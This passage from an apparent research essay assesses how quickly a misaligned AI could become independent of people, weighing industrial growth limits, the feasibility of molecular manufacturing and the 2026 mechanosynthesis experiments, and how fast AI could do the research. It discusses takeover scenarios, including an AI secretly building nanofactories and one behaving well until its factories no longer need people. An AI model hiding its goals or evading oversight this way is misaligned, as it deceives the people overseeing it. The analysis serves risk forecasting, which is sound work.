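Even where the argument works, it applies only to some endpoints. An economy twenty times the size of today's, with people doing one task in twenty, might give an AI overwhelming military power, but the AI would still depend on people for the remaining tasks. A forecaster could therefore expect an industrial explosion soon and still expect AI to gain the capacity to cause human extinction much later.

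### Regulation and slow adoption

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automated industry but doubts that governments could stop it. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. If two equal economies can each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. That gap would put heavy pressure on governments, but Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere seems too strong for the early years. As long as advanced chips come from a handful of companies, a few governments acting together could delay a newcomer considerably.

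Adoption can be slow even if no law slows it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and they want researchers to study how to speed up drug testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the broader view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

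In reply, Binder says he expects capable AI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, because employers could give it a task without first reorganising around it. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the arrival date is uncertain by decades, but for a forecaster who expects capable AI in 2028, slow adoption could be the largest part of the physical delay.

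The record so far is mixed. In another podcast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker says AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. Nearly all of that spread has been software, which an office worker can start using in an afternoon. A mining company that wants to replace its workforce has to buy machines, redesign the site and satisfy safety inspectors. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Running a supply chain is closer to an open-ended task, so AI that does well on tests may be further from managing an economy than its scores suggest.

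### From possible to likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, correctly notes that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder calculates what could happen if machines did all productive work and their owners reinvested heavily. He treats economists' usual forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, predictions that full automation will not happen, and accepts that those predictions may be right.

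An economy can also grow far more slowly than its maximum rate. With free labour, the production methods of 1947 would have allowed output to double in about seven months. The American economy grew far more slowly than that because it had a limited number of workers and people wanted to consume most of what they made. AI might remove the limit on workers without changing how much people want to consume. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of when machines could do nearly all productive work, how likely that is, and how much of the output their owners would reinvest.

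For harm from misaligned AI, the growth rate to assume also depends on who controls industry. While people do, an AI has to work within their laws, budgets and habits, and output might take several years to double even if robots are excellent. Once an AI had taken lasting control, it could ignore consumers and regulators and put almost everything into expansion. It would still have to wait for factories to be built, chip plants to start working and power stations to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect a late loss of control than to expect a long gap between loss of control and self-sufficient AI.

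## Judging whether molecular manufacturing is possible

Scientists still disagree about whether the nanoscale machines needed for molecular manufacturing could work. If they could, a desktop factory might do much of the work for which an AI would otherwise need an industrial economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has imagined an AI killing everyone with such machines. Forecasters could leave this route out if the machines are physically impossible, because a more intelligent AI would not change that.

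### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described two versions of molecular manufacturing. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined "assemblers", tiny mobile devices that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, he concentrated on a desktop factory. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Drexler explained this factory to a leading critic, the chemist Richard Smalley.

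In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. In Drexler's factory, conveyors would carry reactive molecules to tiny positioning devices, and each device would press its molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it would bond. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would join the resulting parts into bigger ones until the products reached everyday size. Because heat makes molecules shake, the devices would have to be very stiff to hit the right spot, which is why Drexler's followers have mostly studied diamond and similar materials.

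Small machines could work fast because their parts have less far to travel. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can repeat its movement a million times as often. It also weighs very little compared with a full-sized machine, so it can process its own weight in material quickly:

time to make its own mass = mass of machine ÷ (mass placed per operation × operations per second)

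A machine made of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second, one at a time, would handle its own mass in about 17 minutes. The probe assembly of a present-day microscope that moves single atoms weighs at least a tenth of a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms. At the same rate, it would take about 300 million years to handle its own mass.

Drexler's own figures are similar to those for the small machine. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance he proposed in *Nanosystems*, including more than a million operations per second for each device and a one-kilogram product made in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours).

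The products would be cheap because a nanofactory could make more nanofactories. After the first one, the cost of another would fall towards the cost of energy and raw materials, and the raw materials could be simple molecules of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Drexler thought such a system could double its equipment in under 10,000 seconds. One gram of machinery could then grow to a tonne in twenty doublings, or about 56 hours, given enough power and material. Binder's energy limits apply to whole economies, so they do not rule this out.

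### How much has to be possible

Drexler called all this "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. Companies and funding agencies later used the word for almost anything very small, and The New Atlantis (2004) joked that politicians who backed the field did not have stain-free "nano-pants" in mind. Drexler switched to "molecular manufacturing", but that term also covers machines with very different capabilities. One researcher, who had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject, separated them into levels and guessed how likely each was to be feasible, meaning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it.

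| Level | What the machines can do | Chance that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Nanoscale machines with an exact atomic structure join small molecules into useful products | Certain, because cells do it |
| Complex | The machines are also intricate and very stiff, work fast in a vacuum, and feed larger machines that make big products | 50% |
| Consequential | They also make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and their own mass in three days or less | 5% to 25% |
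| Advanced nanotechnology in general | Any nanoscale technology, stiff and dry or not, with roughly the same manufacturing power | 20% to 70% |

The ribosome, a molecular machine that joins amino acids into proteins, is the natural example of the core level. It is not stiff, does not work in a vacuum and makes only one class of product, so it does not prove that Drexler's factory is possible, though people often cite it as proof. The researcher calculated the figure for consequential machines by multiplying the 50% estimate for complex ones by a 10% to 50% chance that they could also be cheap and productive. The researcher called all these numbers rough and unstable.

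A machine at the consequential level would take three days to make its own mass, about 26 times as long as the 10,000 seconds Drexler proposed. Anyone who gives the consequential level a 5% to 25% chance should therefore give Drexler's full performance a lower one.

Estimates also depend on which materials are allowed. In an online debate in 2023, one participant gave an 80% chance that a general-purpose nanofactory made of diamond-like material was possible in principle, and another gave between 0 and 10%. When they allowed any material, both gave about a 95% chance that some kind of self-copying machine more impressive than existing microbes was possible. But the sceptic had no idea how much more impressive it could be, so the two had not agreed that a nanofactory was likely.

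If the chance that consequential machines are feasible is 15%, the chance that an AI ever builds them is at most 15%, however intelligent the AI becomes. The limit is higher for a forecast that needs only some powerful nanoscale technology, perhaps a partly biological one.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He thought the fingers would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

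Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a device has to position only the molecule as a whole. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then used the comparison with enzymes to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, Smalley argued, and water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. It would be precise because it kept reactive molecules apart until they reached the right place, and he expected it to be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

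In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that a robot arm could force two molecules to react, but usually not in the way its operator wanted. He thought that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably in such a machine.

Drexler was right that the original finger argument attacked a design he had not proposed. The argument about the list of reactions is much stronger, because nobody could settle it without doing the reactions. Even so, a short list of the right reactions might be enough, since the ribosome makes an enormous variety of proteins with essentially one kind of reaction.

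### What the official reviews found

The US Congress asked for a review of whether molecules that assemble themselves could be useful in manufacturing, and the review committee also considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals for molecular factories. The resulting National Academy of Sciences report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that his calculations used accepted science but that almost nobody had tested the key ideas in a laboratory. It concluded that no one could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become. To be practical for making large objects, they would have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy.

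The committee generously compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations, and in doing so also placed the work outside ordinary engineering. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

Drexler's supporters were fairly pleased. The Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded, called the National Academies report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Britain's Royal Society had been far more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. However, Open Philanthropy found that the Royal Society discussed the subject on only two pages, cited very few sources, and seemed to have the older idea of mobile assemblers in mind.

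Open Philanthropy also interviewed several scientists. Most found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle but doubted parts of Drexler's vision. The physicist Richard Jones, for example, did not see how anyone would get from soft, biological machines to hard, dry ones, but he could not rule it out.

### Why the diamond experiments stopped

In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to turn Drexler's proposal into a research programme. Its members planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures under computer control, then run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023. A computational physicist who reviewed their record that year found that every publication they listed was theoretical and that only one experimental team had joined them.

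One of the theoretical papers shows why the work was difficult by examining a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Because a tool can hold atoms only by bonding to them, the reviewer compared the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulations, the tool was stable by itself, but two tools could fuse if they touched. When the tool pulled back, the carbon pair usually came away with it. A version with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time.

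In a later simulation by the same group, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The reviewer found this hard to believe, and such a large change shows how much the result depended on the method.

The most accurate simulations also take an enormous amount of computing time. According to the head of a company working on molecular nanotechnology, the computing time of the methods needed for these reactions grows with about the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the number of electrons then multiplies the time by 128, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by ten million. The computing time of faster methods grows with the third or fourth power, but their errors are often larger than the energy differences that determine which reaction happens.

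Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of the idea, led the experimental team. He spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Microscope tips often lose their atomic sharpness. On silicon, an operator can restore the tip by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it. Flat, clean diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare, while silicon needed little more than heating and cooling. Moriarty switched to silicon, and his group built a tiny switch they could flip by mechanical force.

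Both obstacles were practical, and neither showed that a diamond nanofactory would violate a law of physics. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty thought atom-by-atom manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials, and he considered silicon more promising than diamond. But he also listed unsolved problems: making larger objects, making them quickly, correcting mistakes, seeing what is being built and mastering the chemistry of surfaces.

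By 2023 scientists had been moving single atoms with scanning probe microscopes for more than three decades. IBM researchers had spelled the company's name in xenon atoms, and others had moved selected silicon atoms with mechanical force alone. Nearly all of this work involved sliding atoms across a flat surface. Moriarty told the reviewer that nobody had yet built even a simple three-dimensional structure with these microscopes, and that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down again was much harder than sliding it.

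### Placing carbon on silicon in 2026

Two 2026 experiments from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have changed that. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the leading theorists of the old diamond project, are among the co-authors.

The company's microscope works upside down compared with an ordinary one. Tool molecules stand on a flat piece of silicon, and the operators build on a broad silicon chip above them. Each tool has three legs and a rigid cage. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. The operators remove the cap with an electrical pulse, switch off the voltage, and lower the chip until the carbon pair bonds to it. Then they pull the chip away, and the pair stays on it if the bond between germanium and carbon breaks.

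In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the chip with hydrogen to make it unreactive, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. The carbon pair landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also arranged nine pairs in an X and attached new pairs to existing ones to form chains of four carbon atoms. Making two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed.

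The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They calculated that the two competing bonds that hold the carbon differ in strength by only about half a percent, and they write that this makes the outcome hard to predict. Simulations are unreliable when energy differences are this small.

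They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. It worked at 77 degrees above absolute zero as well as at 4, and Blue and colleagues used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. (A perfect score in 163 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.)

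These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The team did precise chemistry in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid, by moving two objects together and apart. Stickiness was a problem, but they could reduce it by redesigning the tool or preparing the surface. But the list of reliable reactions is still short and does not yet include placing carbon on diamond.

The tools are also far from ready for factory use. At 93% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.07%. For an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, the tools could fail only about once in 1.4 million attempts. Factories don't need perfection because they inspect parts and discard the bad ones, and Blue and colleagues could remove some stray silicon atoms as an early form of error correction. But inspection takes time. Cowie and colleagues lowered the chip in steps of 50 trillionths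 of a metre and took an image after each one, while Drexler's devices would complete a million operations every second.

Each transfer also uses up a tool, so the operators then have to switch to a fresh one. Chemists made the tools by ordinary methods, and a full-sized microscope does the positioning. A nanofactory would have to recharge its tools and do the positioning with nanoscale machines that it could also manufacture. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make a working part for such a machine.

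### Starting with DNA and proteins

Drexler prefers to start with soft machines made of DNA or protein, which assemble themselves in liquid, and use them to make harder and more precise machines in stages. Open Philanthropy describes his proposed first device as a kind of nanoscale 3D printer. Its moving head would expose chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks floating in the liquid would attach there.

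Researchers have already made some of the components of molecular manufacturing. They can fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo and puts it down elsewhere when chemists change the acidity of the liquid. The National Academy of Sciences described a protein motor that researchers could stop and restart by adding and removing zinc. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold made it much easier to predict the shape of a protein, once one of biology's hardest problems.

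Self-assembly can make enormous numbers of objects at once, which microscopes cannot. Its disadvantage, Moriarty told GiveWell, is that the pieces have to bind weakly at first, so they can slide into place, and strongly later, so the product holds together. He said scientists had very little idea how to get from 20-nanometre structures to millimetre-sized ones, which are 50,000 times longer. Better protein design may help with shapes and weak bonds, but it does not by itself make a floppy protein stiff enough to place single atoms.

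### Have cells already found the best designs?

Another online critic argues that tiny self-copying machines could not do much better than living cells. Cells already use nearly every design that works, the critic says, so anyone who tries to improve on them ends up reinventing them.

The critic rejects the alternatives one at a time. Small metal parts would corrode quickly. Without liquid inside, the components of a tiny machine would stick together, and a vacuum would leak. To control reactions, the machine would need something like an enzyme, which changes shape as it grips and releases molecules. But anything flexible enough to do that shakes violently at normal temperatures, so a rigid arm could not aim it accurately. No one knows how to take carbon atoms off diamond at low temperature, so a machine with a diamond shell would have trouble opening the shell to divide. The critic concludes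 that if the machine needs water, enzymes and ribosomes anyway, mechanical arms add nothing.

This is a good argument against free-living machines that would spread through the environment like bacteria, but it is weaker against a desktop factory, which could draw power from a cable, share one large vacuum pump among all its machines, and receive purified molecules from outside. The factory would not have to divide like a cell, because it could assemble the next factory beside itself. One reply to the critic similarly argued that several changes made together might avoid problems that look fatal when each change is considered separately.

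The 2026 experiments also count against the claim that controlled reactions require enzymes. The tools were rigid cages, and the operators could tell from the microscope image whether a reaction had happened. But the operators worked at extremely low temperatures, and the microscope they used to check the result was vastly larger than a cell.

Cells are also a poor guide to what is possible outside the conditions in which they evolved. People make steel and computer chips, which no organism does. Biology may well be close to the best way of turning sunlight and air into more machinery in the open, while dry machines are better for making computers. An AI could use both biology and dry machines. The critic accepts that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways to kill most of humanity.

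### What missing evidence can show

Drexler's supporters have often pointed out that nobody has refuted him. The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that no one had "been able to sustain a scientific case" against his version of nanotechnology. How much this matters depends on whether someone would have published a refutation if he were wrong.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that nanofactories are feasible, and thinks that if they were infeasible, there would be an 80% chance that someone would have proved it by now. The absence of a proof then raises the forecaster's estimate to 83%. If the chance of a proof were 20% instead, the estimate would rise only to 56%.

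The lower figure is more realistic. A proof would have to cover a vast number of possible materials and designs. One commenter with knowledge of the field added that scientists convince themselves more often than outsiders think that Drexler's plan won't work, but that they gain nothing by publishing their reasons. The commenter thought Smalley's part in the debate had not helped his reputation. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive criticism of it.

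Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating slow progress as evidence of impossibility. The physicist who reviewed the diamond project in 2023 did not go that far, but did write that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had turned out to be too hard. Three years later, a company had done it hundreds of times, using silicon instead of diamond. The diamond problem remains unsolved, but one team's failure after ten months was weak evidence about what a larger effort could do. The researcher who proposed the levels in the table guessed that the world was spending only $10 million to $100 million a year on work well aimed at the goal.

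The new experiments should raise the odds for the complex level somewhat. The researcher's main example of what might make complex machines impossible was a lack of suitable arrangements of atoms, and the experiments show that at least some tools and sites work as designed. They should raise the odds for the consequential level by less, because that level also depends on cost, speed and maintenance, which nobody has tested. A forecaster who was at 50% for complex machines might reasonably move to 55% or 60%, but 90% would be too high, because a chain of four carbon atoms is still far from a factory.

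### Would other self-copying machines do the same job?

The essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute may matter less than it seems. Its author, who admits to knowing little physics, doubts that biology is close to the best possible design. Even if it is, living things can build large machines, as people do. An AI might therefore design organisms that work together, as ants do on a nest, to build a power station or chip plant from plans in their DNA. If that is too difficult, self-copying robot factories would be enough to replace human civilisation. The essay cites an estimate that such factories could double in number every five weeks.

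The argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that disproving nanotechnology would make humanity safe, because robot factories need no new physics. The biological version is more doubtful, because it requires organisms to do far more than any are known to do in nature. One commenter defended it by arguing that fast-breeding animals could in principle supply the material for large biological robots under an AI's remote control. Another replied that this would require either millions of fly-sized organisms to merge without overheating or single flies to do things no fly has ever done.

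Forecasts need to distinguish the three technologies, though, because they grow at very different speeds. A system has to double about thirty times to become a billion times larger. At Drexler's 10,000 seconds per doubling, that takes three and a half days. At five weeks per doubling, it takes almost three years, and at Binder's roughly one year for an automated economy, it takes about thirty years if the growth rate stays constant.

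Five weeks also looks optimistic for factories that have to make everything themselves. A commenter who seemed to know machine shops guessed that a shop would need about five years to reproduce its own contents, even excluding the electronics and other parts it could not make. Early robot factories would probably buy many of their parts, as machine shops do today, and so would depend on outside suppliers.

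The other big difference is that an AI might hide a nanofactory in a cupboard, but people would notice it building mines and robot factories. Another commenter expected an AI that needed those factories to persuade governments and investors to pay for them, and to behave extremely well until they could run without people. People would then have years to discover its goals, though they might have little reason to suspect it. A forecaster who thinks nanofactories are impossible should therefore still expect that machines could replace human workers, but should drop any scenario in which an AI secretly builds the replacements within a few days.

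## Estimating how fast AI could develop molecular manufacturing

Even if molecular manufacturing is physically possible, an AI would have to invent it. Estimates of how long that would take range from days to centuries, largely because forecasters disagree about how much laboratory work thinking can replace.

### Guesses from before the recent advances in AI

The researcher who divided the technology into levels also guessed at arrival dates in the early 2020s. The guesses are for advanced nanotechnology in general, the broadest of those levels, and the researcher called them made up and unstable:

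- If the technology is feasible, the median arrival date is 2110.
- The chance that it arrives by 2040 is 4% to 5%, allowing for the possibility that it is not feasible.
- The chance that it arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first is 1% to 2%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The researcher thought the field had covered perhaps 10% of the distance in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take 315 years, so a median of 2110 assumes progress will speed up a great deal. One commenter thought 1% by 2040 was far too high and put the chance below one in 10,000, because the field would need several breakthroughs in a row and nobody had a profit motive to fund them.

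The gap between the last two guesses comes from AI. The researcher multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that it would then be developed by 2040. The result, about 3%, is roughly two thirds of the total estimate. The researcher thus gave advanced nanotechnology a 20% chance by 2040 if transformative AI came first and about 2% if it did not.

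The 16% now looks much too low. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which implies about 64% by 2040 if the chance rises steadily between those dates. Replacing 16% with 64% raises the result from 3% to 13%. This substitution is rough, because Alexander's AGI only has to be able to do office jobs and need not have transformed anything yet. Zvi would be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, unless people slow development. If AI is nearly certain by 2040, the result approaches 20% and depends entirely on the other two numbers.

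The 40% is the weaker of those two, since the researcher gave no derivation for it. It also applies equally to an AI that arrives in 2030, with ten years to work, and one that arrives in 2039.

### Years of progress per calendar year

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a measure that makes this speed easier to argue about. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have made discoveries and improved processes over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. She then supposes that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace AI would make in each calendar year.

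Her measure distinguishes three views. In the view with the fastest progress, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries, including molecular manufacturing.

On the second view, usually called slow takeoff, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines also do the physical work required, such as making chips. Physical technology would visibly speed up before AI had fully automated science, and the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of that point. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk from AI hold a third view, in which automating science makes research modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down.

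Cotra's own estimate is near the fast end of the range. Epoch AI quotes her as writing that a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

Her measure is an average over many fields, so it can mislead about any single technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. One of their reasons is that the average could be that high even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy fields advanced fast enough. That is true of the average, but molecular manufacturing might be one of the fields that make no progress. It might also advance faster than average, because human progress in it has been slow partly for lack of money and people.

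### Eighty years of work, done faster

Suppose capable AI arrives in 2030, when humans would need another 80 years, until 2110, to develop molecular manufacturing. If AI does all of the remaining work 10 times as fast, the work takes 8 years. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the work takes 0.8 years, or about ten months.

Now suppose that a fifth of the work consists of experiments, and that AI can speed these up only fourfold. The experiments would have taken people 16 years, so they take the AI 4. The other 64 years of work take 6.4 years at 10 times the speed and 0.64 years at 100 times. The totals are 10.4 and 4.6 years. In general:

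development time = human-pace years × (thinking share ÷ thinking speed-up + experimental share ÷ experimental speed-up)

| Speed-up of thinking | No separate limit on experiments | Experiments are a fifth of the work | Experiments are half of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 years | 10.4 years | 14 years |
| 100 times | 0.8 years | 4.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 1 month | 4.1 years | 10.0 years |

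When experiments are a fifth of the work, they take up 38% of the total time at the table's lowest thinking speed and 86% at the middle one. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave four years of experiments. For an AI that already thinks 100 times as fast, raising that to 1,000 times would save only seven months, while doubling the speed of its experiments would save two years.

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to science by assuming that 90% of the work is routine and 10% is insights that have to come one after another. That caps the speed-up at about tenfold, in line with Dario Amodei's estimate that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. But a capable AI might have insights faster too, so this cap is less convincing than one set by the time a chemical reaction takes or a microscope needs to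 cool.

Luuk (2026) simulated the effect of slow tests in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. When each test took 100 times as long, even an AI that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long. The simulation fixed the length of a test in advance, so it cannot show whether a clever AI would find quicker tests.

### Could calculation replace experiments?

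If a superintelligence could calculate the results of most experiments, the experimental share would shrink towards zero and Cotra's fastest view would become plausible. Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and electrons under ordinary conditions, so in principle the behaviour of a nanoscale machine can be calculated.

Like Drexler, Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested starting with proteins, since laboratories routinely make them. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold.

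*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that experiments impose some limit. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

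But the page argues that a good enough thinker can also shorten the time physical work takes. Existing data may already contain the answer to a question. For example, astronomers first tested Einstein's general relativity on new data in 1919, but careful thinkers could already trust it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. An AI could also find faster tests, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever theory is right.

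Mercury is a favourable example because a planet's orbit is simple and astronomers had measured Mercury's for a long time. The page's other historical case, the Human Genome Project, is closer to engineering. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment. This shows that improved tools can greatly speed up laboratory work, but researchers had to spend years in laboratories improving them.

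The main argument against relying on calculation is the amount of computing it requires. A computational physicist gives the example of a salt crystal with 28 electrons. An exact description, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, would need more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. If a quick method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a small supercomputer, a more accurate one might take 100 minutes. The accurate method would take two years for 1,000 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000. It was still 8% off for a basic electrical property of diamond.

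More computers would help little, because the accurate method's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. A thousand times as much computing power would let it handle fewer than six times as many electrons. An AI would do better to find a better approximation, but nobody has shown whether a good enough one exists.

AlphaFold is the best precedent for such a shortcut. It learned from a large collection of protein structures measured in laboratories. The head of the nanotechnology company who described the computation needed to simulate these reactions points out that no such collection exists for diamond-like machine parts. An AI could train a fast approximation, but without measurements it could not tell whether the approximation was right. He expects "years of hard-won lab work", whether a human or a machine does it. As counterevidence, he mentions a machine-learned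 model that was trained only on crystals but also worked well for liquids and gases.

He is more optimistic about larger components. Parts that are stiff enough and move slowly enough that they don't break or form chemical bonds require much less computation, and he thinks AI could greatly speed up their design. Calculation might therefore replace many experiments on gears and arms long before it replaces experiments on the reactions that build them.

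Some failures are hard to foresee because nobody knows to look for them. For example, atoms on silicon and gold surfaces rearrange themselves in ways that methods using less computing power do not predict. The company head compares predicting such things without experiments to guessing how many fingers he is holding behind his back, which a billion years of thought would not make easier. Someone who disagreed with him imagined 10,000 of the smartest people thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing molecular manufacturing.

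The comparison with hidden fingers is too strong, because chemistry, unlike the number of fingers, follows from known laws. But those laws help only if the AI can calculate the answer in time. If the calculation would take longer than the experiment, the AI should do the experiment.

CBN Nano Technologies' 2026 experiments were a small test of how well calculations predict experimental results. The first tool's two competing bonds were almost equally strong, and on bare silicon Blue and colleagues could seldom plan more than about five steps in a row. They expected the redesigned tool to work every time because they had calculated that the bond holding the carbon was about 6% stronger than its competitor, and it did. Cowie and colleagues built a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before, and their simulations matched it.

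Calculation can therefore already guide the design of these tools when the margins are wide. An AI could look for designs with wide margins, much as engineers make a bridge stronger than it needs to be. It would probably still need some experiments, though it might need far fewer than a human team. Making two side-by-side chains takes four transfers, and Cowie and colleagues repeated each one between 32 and 197 times to learn how often it worked.

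An AI would also need a laboratory for the experiments. According to the company head, a laboratory would need years to make the right molecules and study the surfaces before it could begin. CBN Nano Technologies has now done some of this, so an AI that could use or copy its equipment would have a head start. Otherwise, building the laboratories alone could take more than a year.

Several years of experiments would be a serious obstacle to an AI that needs molecular manufacturing to take control, because people could find and close its laboratories in that time. If the AI were already in control, the experiments would only delay its self-sufficiency.

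### What AI has achieved with and without laboratories

Some research can be done entirely on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how quickly such research has moved this year. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written after receiving about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of the company's most thorough ChatGPT mode. Mathematicians also keep a public table of 126 records for the largest known networks of certain kinds. By 7 October, they had replaced records 192 times in 2026, and 80 of the entries had changed at least once.

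An AI can work this fast partly because a computer can check many of the answers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic checking removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and that other sciences will need to remove their own bottlenecks before they speed up as much. The laboratory equivalent of a proof checker would be a machine that could build and test any proposed molecular device, which is close to the technology the AI would be trying to invent.

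Protein design falls between mathematics and laboratory science. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of years of experimental work. But a protein that has to hold part of a machine steady or respond to a signal needs the right stiffness or electrical behaviour as well as the right shape. The computational physicist doubts that an AI could get all of this right in the first few attempts.

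People still choose many of the experiments in laboratory science and do much of the physical work. Google's Co-Scientist proposes biomedical hypotheses and has AI agents debate and rank them, but human experts decided which ones to test in the laboratory. A different system with a similar name, Coscientist, planned and ran chemistry experiments in 2023. *Physical AI* (2026) describes such work as progress within problems and facilities that people have largely defined. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments are standard. Inverted microscopes that operate at four degrees above absolute zero are far from standard.

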